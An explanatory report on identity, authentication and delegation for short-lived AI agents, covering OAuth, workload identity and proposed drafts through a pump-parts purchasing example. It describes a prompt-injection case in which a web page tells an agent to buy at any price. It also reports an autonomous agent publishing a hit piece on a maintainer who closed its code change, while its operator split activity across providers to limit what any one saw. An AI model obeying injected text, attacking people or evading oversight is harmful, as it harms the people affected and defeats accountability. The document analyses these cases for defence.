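# Authentication, reputation and delegation for short-lived AI agents acting without human intervention

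## Why short-lived agents strain identity systems built for people

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out on other systems, such as querying a database or placing an order. Many agents can also start other agents to handle parts of a job, and some of these run for only a few seconds. The service that receives an agent's request often belongs to another organisation, and it must decide whether to accept the request. Identity and access management is the branch of computer security that deals with this decision. Its tools were developed for people with accounts and for servers that run for months. Both register once, log in repeatedly and build up a history, whereas an agent that exists for thirty seconds barely has time to register.

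An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts and who is accountable for its actions. An *agent instance* is one running copy of an agent, from start to termination. A *sub-agent* is an agent instance that another agent creates to do part of its task.

### Authentication, keys and certificates

A service that receives a request must answer two questions, which Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) phrase in *Beyond the Sum* as "Who are you?" and "What are you allowed to do?" It answers the first through authentication and the second through authorization. In an office building, the receptionist authenticates people by comparing their faces with the photos on their passes, and the lock on the server room handles authorization by opening only for some passes.

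NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication more narrowly in its 2025 Digital Identity Guidelines, as proving possession and control of something, such as a password or key, that belongs to an existing account. The guidelines use "person" for natural persons only. They do not explicitly address authentication between machines or access to programming interfaces on someone else's behalf, which make up most of what an agent does.

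A password is a secret that both sides know, so anyone who learns it can use it. Key pairs remove the need to share a secret. Software generates two linked numbers, a private key that its holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may know. The holder uses the private key to compute a digital signature over a message. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. To authenticate a caller, a service sends a fresh random value, the caller signs it without revealing the private key, and the service checks the signature. The value must be fresh because a signature alone doesn't prevent replay, in which an attacker records a signed message and sends it again.

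A computer can make a key pair in a fraction of a second, but the pair doesn't show who owns it. That information comes from a certificate, a document in which an issuer, known as a certificate authority, ties a name to a public key and signs the result. A service that trusts the issuer can then accept an unfamiliar caller based on whatever checks the issuer made before signing. Issuers can also revoke a certificate, which means cancelling it before it expires. Certificates, passwords and tokens are all *credentials*, data that let their holder prove an identity or a permission. Systems that accept credentials from the same issuer form a *trust domain*.

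The mathematics behind these keys is less settled than it was. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Agent identity systems would mostly need to change algorithms, since the steps of signing and checking stay the same. A key that lasts a minute is easy to replace, but issuers' long-lived signing keys are a greater concern because anyone who could forge an issuer's signature could create any identity in its trust domain.

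### How a person lets an application act for them

People have long wanted software to do things in their name, and the crude way is to hand over a password. The application then has to store it, gets access to everything in the account, and exposes all of it if somebody breaks in. The user can only shut one application out by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. OAuth, the usual standard for this kind of access, replaces the password with a limited credential. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, explains it with a user who wants a printing service to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. A third party, the *authorization server*, decides on access and issues tokens. The photo site is the *relying service*, the one that receives the request and must decide whether to accept it. The usual sequence runs as follows:

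1. The printing service requests access, normally by sending the user's browser to the authorization server.
2. The user logs in there and approves the request. The browser returns to the printing service with a temporary code.
3. The printing service sends this code to the authorization server and authenticates itself.
4. The authorization server checks both and issues an access token.
5. The printing service presents the token to the photo site.
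6. The photo site validates the token and hands over the photos.

The printing service never sees the password. Its token has a lifetime and a scope, for example permission to read photos but not to change them. The current draft of *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) also notes that the authorization server evaluates its access policy only when it creates a token, so afterwards the relying service need only check that the token is valid. The drawback is that a decision can remain in effect after the circumstances in which the server made it have changed.

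Many of these tokens are *bearer tokens*. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use, so a thief can use a stolen one. *Proof of possession* addresses this by requiring the presenter to show that it also holds a private key tied to the token. Hardt and colleagues recommend it but do not require it.

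OAuth's client credentials grant lets an application log in as itself, without a person present, and receive access that somebody arranged with the authorization server beforehand. Much unattended software already works this way. But somebody must make that arrangement for each application with each server, and an agent that approaches a supplier for the first time has no arrangement with it.

### Ana's pump parts

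Suppose Ana, who works in purchasing at a manufacturer, authorises an agent to buy pump parts for at most 5,000 euros by Friday. The agent starts 200 sub-agents, which live for about 30 seconds each and ask suppliers for quotes. One of them finds the parts and orders them through a parts distributor's agent, and no person monitors any of these steps.

The number of sub-agents is plausible. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, says on its help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* that its product can run up to 300 sub-agents at once and make more than 4,000 tool calls (requests to outside programs) in a single task. These are the vendor's own figures, and it advertises the feature for search and batch processing rather than for spending money. But collecting quotes is close to search, and only the last step of Ana's errand is a purchase.

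If each of the 200 sub-agents sent Ana through the approval steps above, and she spent ten seconds on each request, she would need 33 minutes to approve them all, though each sub-agent runs for only half a minute. She would also soon stop reading the requests. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, expects users to face thousands of such requests and to approve them by reflex. Alternatively, the purchasing agent could give every sub-agent a copy of its own token. The suppliers could not then tell the sub-agents apart, and each copy would be good for the full 5,000 euros. Unless something tracked their combined spending, the sub-agents could spend up to a million euros of Ana's money instead of the 5,000 she intended.

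### The 2025 statement of the problem

In January 2025, Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, both of the company Fewsats, made five claims about why identity systems would fail agents like Ana's. They advocate for agents to take part in markets as buyers and sellers, and they support these claims with reasoning rather than measurements.

One problem is speed. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino expect systems to create and destroy agents thousands of times a second, while even ACME, the protocol through which websites obtain certificates automatically, takes minutes. An agent that lives for milliseconds would be gone before its certificate arrived. A lifetime of milliseconds looks exaggerated, at least for agents that have to wait for a language model to answer, but the thirty seconds in Ana's case is still too short. The argument is weaker for issuers in general, because a company can run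 its own issuer next to its own software. Products for *workload identity*, which give an identity to running software rather than to a person, already do this.

Another claim is that agents lack a physical anchor. Strong identity checks on people rely on phones, passports and fingerprints, and software has none of these. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe an agent as an entity with "no body, no persistent memory, and no legal standing". They add that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run many identical copies at once, so only a tie to particular hardware could make one copy unique. But they also say that an agent's legal standing comes from its principal. Ana has a passport and her employer has an entry in a company register, so an anchor does exist, but it is two steps away from the sub-agent that places the order, and the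 supplier needs some way to trace the connection.

Identity systems built for people also depend on hierarchies that rarely change. Employees get permissions from their departments, contractors get a limited subset, and an administrator can keep up with the occasional changes. A purchasing agent builds a tree of 200 sub-agents in a moment and discards it half a minute later. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino want each sub-agent to carry cryptographic proof of its relationship to its parent, which the protocols for sharing logins between organisations never had to provide. They also consider OAuth's scopes too coarse for a single narrow task and its exchanges too slow for software that grants and withdraws access continuously.

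Faster infrastructure does not obviously solve the problem of trust. An account history or a business registration reassures strangers only because someone has maintained it for years. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino find that current infrastructure offers no clear way for an agent to earn the same trust in a fraction of a second. They see promise in zero-knowledge systems, which let an agent prove something about itself without revealing unnecessary details. Combined with verifiable credentials, such a proof could show that a trusted parent created the agent, or that it has done similar work successfully before. They think this could give even a short-lived identity a meaningful reputation. To ease the issuing bottleneck, they also propose letting agents generate their own key pairs and prove ownership without waiting for anyone. Used alone, this makes the trust problem worse, because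 fraudsters can also create new identities freely and abandon them just as easily.

In their last claim, about logs, they imagine agents creating thousands of child identities per second, each performing hundreds of operations. Taken literally, that would produce at least a hundred thousand log entries per second, too many for any auditor to read. Ana's errand is much smaller. If it used the 4,000 tool calls that Moonshot AI advertises, its log would fit in a modest file that a program could search easily. At this scale, the open question is whether an investigator could learn anything useful from the entries, such as which of the 200 sub-agents placed the order and on whose instructions.

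People who work on identity standards disagree about how badly agents strain existing systems. Otsuka and colleagues write that these systems "have collapsed" under agents. South argues that OAuth works well when an agent operates inside one trust domain while its user is present, but may fall short when the agent crosses domains, works unattended or has a great deal of autonomy. South's view seems closer to the truth, but even on that view OAuth may fall short for Ana's agent, which meets all three conditions. Otsuka and colleagues also cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are long-lived secrets that work much like passwords for programs. The organisations that share keys have a simpler problem than any of the five claims describes, because they haven't given their agents separate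 identities.

### Who is acting, by whose authority, and with what record

The distributor's system receives an order for pump seals from a process that started twelve seconds ago. The distributor would like to know which software sent the order, where it runs and which company runs it. The claims about slow issuers and missing bodies concern this problem of identification. The distributor also needs to know whose authority lies behind the order. Ana gave her permission to the purchasing agent, which passed some of it to the sub-agent, but the distributor has no evidence yet that the 5,000-euro limit and the Friday deadline came with it. Such a sequence of grants is a *delegation chain*, and the claim about shifting hierarchies concerns these chains. Before filling the order, the distributor would also like to see some history that makes payment likely. If the wrong seals arrive, both companies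 will need evidence of what happened from a sub-agent that no longer exists.

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. A thief with a copy of Ana's bearer token presents real authority under a false identity. A genuine copy of a respected company's agent may have no permission from Ana. And a sub-agent can have a valid certificate and a properly limited grant from a firm that opened last week and has no track record.

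Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating an answer to one question as if it answered the others. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives. South draws a similar distinction within authentication, where the service must verify the agent as a piece of software, and also verify the user and what that user meant to delegate. South finds that, in practice, agents often act in ways that nobody can distinguish from their users' own actions. The distributor would then see an order from Ana, with nothing to show that her agent had placed it.

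So far, official guidance does little more than list questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether its identity data should last only as long as a task, and how to tie its actions back to a human authorization. They propose to begin inside enterprises, where an organisation controls both the agents and the systems they reach, and to leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. Ana's sub-agent belongs to the group left for later, because it is external to the distributor, which has no reason yet to trust its source.

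## What is being identified: a model, a configuration, a running copy or a responsible party

If the distributor asks which agent sent the order for pump seals, a true answer could be the name of a language model, a description of how Ana's company set the agent up, the particular process that opened the connection, or the company that will pay. Otsuka and colleagues treat these as four types of identity and warn that conflating them leads to solutions that don't fit the problem.

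The table below sets them out. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. A model card is the developer's own description of a model's training data, intended use and test results. An agent card is a similar file about a configured agent.

| Meaning of "identity" | What it covers | Evidence | How long it lasts | Question for the relying service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
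| Trained model | Weights, architecture, training history | Model card, hash of the weights | Until the developer retrains the model | What is this software capable of? |
| Configured agent | Instructions, tools, memory | Agent card, hash of the instructions | A session or a task | What did somebody set it up to do? |
| Running instance | One process on one machine | Short-lived certificate or token | As long as the process runs | Which copy sent this request? |
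| Delegated role | Authority from a principal | Signed token that leads back to the principal | Until the grant ends | For whom is it acting, and within what limits? |

The delegated role differs from the other three. Otsuka and colleagues note that any model, agent or workload can carry a grant, much as anyone can hold a power of attorney. The delegated role is also the only one of the four that leads to somebody with legal standing.

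The quality of the evidence varies widely. A model card is a voluntary disclosure and doesn't prove that the model in use is the one it describes. A hash of the weights would be more exact, but the distributor can't compute it because the weights are on someone else's server. Operators write their own agent cards, and no third party vouches for them. Evidence about the running instance is better, since a workload identity system issues a credential only after attestation, a check on which software is running and where. Even so, the system authenticates what Otsuka and colleagues call "the container" and does not examine the content. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of SPIFFE, a common standard for workload identity, which attests the machine or container but not the model weights inside it.

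Ramil and colleagues worry about an operator who registers a valid identity, builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model. They propose detecting this by comparing an agent's measured behaviour with what its declared model should produce. That could work for an agent that trades for months, but a sub-agent that sends one order and exits produces almost no behaviour to measure. The obvious alternative is specialised trusted hardware, which Ramil and colleagues leave out of their design so that it will run on more systems.

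### Copies, edits and substitutions

Suppose Ana's purchasing agent and the distributor's sales agent run on the same commercial model, but one is instructed to push the price down and the other to hold it up. A supplier that approved or banned agents by model would treat them alike. Hashes of their instructions would differ, but the supplier couldn't recover the instructions from the hashes. To judge whether the instructions were acceptable, it would have to see them or trust somebody who had.

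Suppose that halfway through the errand Ana's agent opens a web page containing a hidden instruction to buy from that seller at any price. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The model and the process are the same and Ana's grant is still valid, so every credential would still pass a check. Even a hash of the agent's standing instructions would match, because the hostile text arrived through the page. If Ana herself raises the limit to 6,000 euros, the same instance can carry on, but it needs a new grant, and nobody should be able to broaden the old one by editing a prompt.

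Expanding the agent to 200 copies creates 200 instances with the same model and configuration, provided each copy makes its own key pair. If the copies share a private key, no service can tell them apart cryptographically. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) treat an instance as roughly one chat session, meaning a user plus a history of interaction. They would let a saved session keep its identifier when the user reopens it. Two branches that continue from the same point would get separate identifiers, each linked to the common ancestor, because neither branch need affect the other unless they interact or change something they share.

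By that rule, Ana's copies get 200 identifiers. That seems right for finding out which copy ordered the seals, though they all still share her budget of 5,000 euros.

In the last case, the sub-agents that collect quotes run on a smaller, cheaper model than the agent that started them. They also have a different configuration and run as separate processes, and only the grant connects them to that agent. A supplier that accepted the purchasing agent because its model did well in safety tests would be relying on results for a model the sub-agents don't use.

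*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft specification, proposes an optional statement of which main model an agent uses. If that model changes, the agent must obtain fresh evidence before it gets further tokens. But a single agent may still send individual operations to other models, so the statement doesn't establish which model decided, for example, to place an order. The draft defines no comparable statement about the agent's instructions, so rewriting its prompt wouldn't trigger the same requirement.

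### One client identifier for many running copies

In OAuth, a client is an application that requests access, and the authorization server recognises it by its client identifier. The printing service in the photo example could be one company with one website, so it hardly mattered whether the identifier meant the program or the running copy. An agent platform registers once and runs many instances, one for each user session or task, under the same identifier. Services can identify only the platform, and in McGuinness's words every agent session "collapses into one identity". If one of Ana's sub-agents floods a supplier with requests, a supplier that relies on the client identifier must block the whole platform or nobody.

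The ambiguity is older than AI agents. When the people who write the OAuth standards discussed letting clients register themselves automatically, some took "client" to mean a single copy of a program. Others objected that all copies had always shared an identifier, and that registering each one separately would lose the information that they were the same software. An investigator can't tell copies apart if they share an identifier, but a service can't apply a single policy to the program if each copy has its own. Registering each copy separately would also leave Ana with 200 registrations that are useless half a minute later.

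*Client instances are actors not new clients* has the way out in its title. The client identifier goes on naming the software, and a separate identifier names the instance that acted. McGuinness's draft works like this:

1. The agent platform, or another authority that the authorization server trusts, creates an identifier for each new instance. It must be unique and must stay the same for as long as the instance runs.
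2. The instance presents this identifier to the authorization server as part of its evidence and shows that it holds a private key.
3. The authorization server puts the instance's identity into the access token next to the client identifier, and ties the token to that key.
4. If the instance starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent presents evidence of its own and does not borrow its parent's.

The identifier must not be derived from the key, so that an instance can change keys and still appear as the same instance in the records. This fix is sensible, but the platform will typically vouch for its own agents, and a supplier that doesn't trust the platform gains little from more statements from it.

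None of this is a standard yet. The profile is one person's draft, and it rests on McGuinness's *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026), another individual draft, which McGuinness has since replaced. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind OAuth, has been discussing the question all year. Participants in an OAuth meeting in June asked whether they could hand all of agent identity to WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, according to notes from the IETF (2026). They also noted that McGuinness's proposal was somewhat different, with an instance identifier separate from the class identifier. By July, according to IETF notes, WIMSE's editors had revised their architecture document's explanation of the difference between a workload and a workload instance.

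The two groups then discussed client identifiers in a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, concedes that people in the field have "not always been terribly precise" about software and its instances. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that creates a sub-agent, and asks what information the service on the other end needs about it.

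### Identifiers that lead to somebody accountable

Ana remains the principal when her agent's instructions change, when it splits into 200 and when a sub-agent runs on another model. This is a good reason to link the agent's identifier to somebody accountable. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed unique identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the organisation that runs the agent for its users).

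Chan and colleagues developed this into a fuller design. Each instance has an ID consisting of a unique string and attributes such as a description of the system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created it or that it created. They would include the user's identity only where the stakes are high, for instance when an agent works with critical infrastructure.

In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, police use these links to trace a scammer. A user starts an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates sub-agents with several different deployers, and each sub-agent must give the telephone company its ID before making calls. When victims complain, the police look up the call records, follow the IDs from the sub-agents to the original agent and find the user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that police could also trace the sub-agents' internet addresses, so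 the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also choose deployers that don't issue IDs, unless the telephone company insisted on them. A user can also break the link between an old instance and a new one by pasting the old conversation into a new session.

An ID also needs checks to be reliable, because someone could alter it in transit, forge one in a deployer's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think that existing encryption, signatures and ways of binding an ID to an agent's output can counter all of these. They set aside whether the issuer is honest and whether the ID's attributes are accurate, although they note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it. If the checks fail, an attacker's agent can pose as someone else's, and an innocent user can be blamed. Chan and colleagues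 therefore recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would let agents without IDs keep some access.

*AICID* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI systems that write scientific papers, requires every identifier to link to the ORCID (a researcher identifier) of at least one person, who must log in to authorise it. If a paper turns out to contain fabricated data, the link identifies who is responsible. The rule deliberately stops automated systems from creating records unsupervised. That is reasonable for an AI scientist with a list of publications, but Ana's agent starts 200 sub-agents with nobody watching, so no one is there to authorise an identifier for each. Such an identifier could belong to the purchasing agent or to Ana's company, and the sub-agents would need another way to show their connection to it.

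One objection to all these schemes is that a service often doesn't need to know who anyone is. Flanagan points out that a service can establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it, as a cinema checks a ticket without asking who bought it. If Ana's agent pays in advance for standard seals, the distributor needs only a valid payment and a delivery address, but if the agent wants thirty days' credit, the distributor needs to know who will owe the money.

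Flanagan also lists reasons other than safety for identifying agents. An agent that compares prices and buys without anyone seeing an advertisement threatens some sellers' business, so those sellers want to know when they are dealing with one.

Flanagan's position seems right for most requests, since a service can limit the possible harm by refusing requests, capping their number or taking payment first. It is less convincing where an agent can do damage without the service ever having a chance to refuse.

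### What "this is a bot" left open in the MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires new code to have a human in the loop who can show that they understand it. In February 2026 an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change, which Shambaugh closed as a matter of routine. The agent responded by publishing an angry post about his character, as he recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

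To decide about the code, Shambaugh only needed to know that the contributor was an AI agent with no human taking part. Once the post was online, he needed a person who could explain it, stop the agent and answer for the harm, and knowing that the agent was a bot didn't help him find one. DiResta calls this attribution collapse in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*. An outsider can't tell whether an agent is posing as a person, carrying out a person's wishes or substituting its own judgement for theirs, so responsibility becomes unclear.

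Shambaugh learned a good deal about the running agent from its public activity on GitHub, the code-hosting site. A follow-up on The Shamblog shows the agent working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack about eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, though the activity couldn't show what instructions somebody had given it beforehand.

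The operator then came forward anonymously. According to the account The Shamblog published, the operator ran the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for autonomous agents, inside an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent did, and mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

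So there was no single model to name. The configuration was uncertain too, because the file that defined the agent's personality included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when lines such as "Don't stand down" had been added. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. These are the estimates of the attack's target, though he also sets out evidence against his preferred explanation. Since a human may have written the attack, even the claim that its author was a bot was an inference.

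The operator could post to the agent's blog, which showed that they controlled the blog but not who they were. Shambaugh found clues to the person's location and demographic but chose not to publish them. In June, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still listed the deployer as unknown. Shambaugh did get some of what he needed, since the agent's GitHub account became inactive after he asked the operator to shut the agent down. But he could make that request only because the operator had chosen to contact him anonymously.

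An identifier alone would not have changed much. Chan and colleagues' design relies on deployers to issue IDs, and they admit that they haven't worked out how to handle users who run agents themselves. They suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates without manual work. Such a service could have given Rathbun an ID, but Rathbun already had a stable identifier in its GitHub account. It lacked a link from that account to a person whom someone with good cause could reach. Shambaugh wants rules that make operators traceable and require platforms to enforce them. Chan and colleagues concede that a determined operator might still borrow someone else's ID. Someone running a casual experiment probably wouldn't bother.

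### How identifiers let services link a person's activities

Making operators traceable would also create more records about people whose agents are harmless. Flanagan compares someone who visits several airline websites with someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The instructions reveal the person's purpose and limits as well as the interest in flights that a browsing history would show. No airline needs all of this information, but services that can match their records may be able to reconstruct it.

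*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) compares a recurring agent ID to the cookies that track people across websites. A long-running assistant would reveal a great deal about its user's preferences even if its ID contained no name, and advertisers, political campaigns or governments could then try to influence that particular assistant. The paper leaves open whether anyone who has an agent's ID should be able to contact the agent, and how to keep attackers from using IDs to pick out particular agents and their users.

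Short-lived agents have a privacy advantage, because an identifier that disappears after thirty seconds links very little. Adding a shared ID that links the agents helps police trace scam calls, but it also removes that advantage. If all 200 sub-agents carry the purchasing agent's ID, every supplier they contact receives the same ID, and the suppliers can combine their records to see what Ana's company is buying and from whom it is seeking quotes.

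Per-service identifiers are a partial remedy. An issuer can compute a different identifier for each service from the principal's account, the service's name and a secret key. A supplier then recognises Ana's company when it returns, but two suppliers can't match their identifiers for it. In 2024, DiResta and others proposed a separate pseudonym for each service in credentials that prove someone is a real person.

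Using a separate identifier for each service hides the connection between requests only if nothing else in them reveals it. Two hundred enquiries for the same unusual pump seal within half a minute, all for delivery to the same town, are easy to match without any identifier. Per-service identifiers also hinder honest cooperation between services. In another of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, several services report the same malfunctioning agent to its deployer, which investigates because the reports concern one ID. With separate identifiers, only the issuer could tell that the reports concerned the same agent.

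With selective disclosure, the issuer signs the other facts in a credential so that the holder can reveal some and withhold the rest. Ana's agent could show that it may buy pump parts until Friday without giving her name. If it revealed that she will pay up to 5,000 euros, the seller would have little reason to charge less, but a zero-knowledge proof could show that an order is within the limit without revealing the limit. Otsuka and colleagues add that such proofs can stop services from recognising the same credential when an agent presents it in different places. An ordinary signature would let them recognise it, because the signature is identical each time.

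None of these techniques prevents a service from demanding more than it needs, and DiResta expects demands to grow. The US Social Security number began in 1936 to record payments, on a card that said not to use it for identification. Tax authorities, banks and private companies adopted it anyway, and it became a national identifier in practice. People do distinguish between uses. In a US survey that DiResta conducted with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than 75% of respondents said they would use digital credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25% would for social media.

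As a workable compromise, Ana's suppliers could receive a per-service identifier and proof of her agent's authority, while the issuer keeps the link to her company and discloses it only under defined conditions, such as a court order. Such an arrangement would have given Shambaugh an issuer to contact. However, the issuer would hold a database of who runs which agents, and Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal such a database and overreaching governments could force its owner to open it.

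## How an agent that lives for seconds proves its identity

A new agent instance starts with no credential to prove its identity to a supplier, and nobody is there to type in a password. The usual shortcut is for a developer to copy an API key into the program's settings, so all 200 of Ana's sub-agents share the same secret. The IETF's *Workload Identity* (2025) points out that somebody has to distribute and replace such secrets, and that anyone who steals one can impersonate the program. Storing the key in a vault doesn't help much, because the agent then needs a credential to open the vault.

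Workload identity lets an agent prove its identity without first being given a secret. An operating system already records facts about each process, including the user account it runs under and the container it runs in. A process can't choose these properties, so a platform can read them and issue a credential based on them. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that this suits short-lived agents because no one has to set anything up for each agent beforehand.

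### From start-up to certificate in SPIRE

SPIFFE is an open standard that defines names and credentials for running software, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE, together with the IETF's WIMSE work, as the most mature option for authenticating agents.

An administrator first writes a registration entry, which pairs a name with conditions. Ana's company might decide that any container running under a certain account on its purchasing machines gets the name "quote-collector". SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next, which for one of Ana's sub-agents would run as follows:

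1. A helper program starts on each machine. SPIRE's documentation calls it an agent, though it has nothing to do with AI.
2. The helper proves to a SPIRE server which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud it hands over an identity document that Amazon supplies to the machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon.
3. The server sends the helper the registration entries for that machine. The helper makes a key pair for each entry, the server signs a certificate for it, and the helper stores both.
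4. A sub-agent starts and asks the helper for its identity over a local connection, without presenting a password.
5. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is calling, and looks up its account, container and other properties.
6. The helper compares these with the registration entries and hands over the matching certificate and private key.

The first three steps can happen long before Ana's errand, so the sub-agent waits only for a local lookup.

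The connection in step 4 deliberately has no login, so the helper and the programs it serves must share a machine, as *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) notes. The helper also relies on the operating system, so an attacker who controls that system can feed it false answers. The ride-hailing company Uber runs SPIRE on more than 250,000 machines. Uber's *Our Journey Adopting SPIFFE/SPIRE* rules out registering every identity on every machine, because one compromised machine would then expose them all.

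Storing certificates in advance makes step 6 fast, but it can make instances harder to tell apart. If twenty of Ana's sub-agents run on one machine and match the same entry, they receive the same certificate and private key. A supplier can then establish that the caller is one of Ana's quote collectors, but not which one.

Separating them requires an entry for each instance or a different procedure. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes a certificate for each instance that is valid for one session. In Ni and Liu's *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (2026), each agent makes its own key pair and signs its certificate request to show that it holds the private key. A local proxy adds the attestation evidence and passes the request to the issuer. Ni and Liu's design seems the better one for short-lived agents, but it was an individual draft that expired in September.

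### Proving possession of the key

An agent that uses an API key or a bearer token sends the whole secret with every request, so a thief may find it in places such as log files. The main difference between the two is that a bearer token usually expires sooner.

A copied certificate cannot be used to impersonate the sub-agent without the matching private key. When the sub-agent opens an encrypted connection, it signs data specific to that connection with its private key, and the service checks the signature against the certificate. The service proves its identity in the same way, so the sub-agent knows it has reached the right service. A thief who extracted the private key from the machine could pose as the sub-agent only until the certificate expired.

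This check covers only the two ends of the connection. Large services often end the encrypted connection at a gateway and forward the request internally, so the program that handles the order never receives the agent's signature. A common workaround is to write the caller's name into a header, a labelled line at the top of the request. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* warns that if the agent's own framework fills in that header and the service accepts it, the agent effectively chooses its own principal.

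WIMSE, the IETF's workload identity group, addresses this by having the agent sign the request as well as the connection. Lombardo, in *Assembly Required*, describes two kinds of WIMSE credential, certificates and Workload Identity Tokens. Such a token contains the agent's identifier and public key under the issuer's signature. A thief can't use it alone, because the agent must also prove that it holds the private key, and WIMSE offers two ways to do so:

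- With a proof token, the agent signs a second, very short-lived token to accompany the request.
- With an HTTP Message Signature, the agent signs chosen parts of the request itself, such as its destination and a hash of its contents.

If somebody changes Ana's order from 10 seals to 1,000 in transit, a signature that covers the contents will no longer match, but a signature that covers only the destination still will. The service must therefore require the signature to cover every part of the request that must not change.

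*aiAuthZ* (2026) argues that existing workload credentials tie identity to a program, session or token and leave individual tool calls unauthenticated. It also argues that nothing in these credentials limits what an agent may ask for in a call. Signed requests address much of the first problem but not the second.

### Web Bot Auth for public websites

Some of Ana's suppliers have only a public website, with no account or authorization server for her agents to use. Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by the name they give in a header, which any program can fake, or by internet address, which many customers of a cloud provider may share. An IETF working group has been developing Web Bot Auth, which uses HTTP Message Signatures to identify these visitors.

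The agents' operator publishes its public keys at a fixed location on its domain. When an agent visits a site, it signs the site's name along with a start and end time, and tells the site where to find the operator's keys. The site fetches the keys, usually keeps a copy for later visits, and checks the signature. The signature can't be reused at another site or after the end time.

The result shows a supplier that the operator of a certain domain stands behind the visit. If the operator is a large agent platform, the supplier learns nothing about Ana or her company, and all the platform's agents may look alike. The operator could publish a separate key for each instance, but adding a key to a public list for thirty seconds makes little sense when sites keep copies of the list. Web Bot Auth is therefore suited to identifying whose bot is visiting, but a site that wants to know which instance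 it is dealing with needs something more.

### Trusting a platform once

A distributor can't rely on a certificate from Ana's company unless it trusts the company's issuer. SPIFFE handles this through federation, in which two trust domains exchange the public keys needed to check each other's credentials (*Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD*, 2025). However, many outside services use OAuth and require an access token from their own authorization server, where someone must normally register each agent first.

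Carleton, Steele and colleagues (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, want to replace those registrations with a single registration of the platform. Like McGuinness, they want services to be able to attribute an action to a single agent. Their proposal works like this:

1. An administrator at the outside service registers the platform's issuer once, including where to find its public keys. The administrator also decides what its agents may do.
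2. The platform creates an agent and gives it an identifier that it will never reassign. It doesn't notify the service.
3. When the agent needs access, the platform signs a short-lived grant that names the agent and the authorization server.
4. The agent presents the grant. The authorization server checks the signature, accepts the agent even if it has never seen it before, and issues an access token under its own policy.

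In Carleton and colleagues' example, the platform states that an agent belongs to a company's databases team. Each service then decides what access to give. A ticket tracker lets the team's agents read tickets and write comments, which is less than its human members can do, while a log service gives agents the same access as the team. A second agent from the team also gets access on its first request. The grant in the example lasts five minutes. Agents can also have readable nicknames, but services must not base decisions on them because a nickname can imitate another agent or a person.

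*WIMSE Headless JWT Authentication and Authorization* (Levy and Singhal, 2025) already described trading a signed token for access as common among workloads. Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake let customers' workloads authenticate in a similar way, without fixed API keys. Carleton and colleagues add the rule that an unknown agent is acceptable if it comes from a known platform.

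It is also far from being a standard. The 2 November version is an individual draft, which its editors call early and exploratory. They work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity, but say the draft represents neither a shipped design nor their employers' position.

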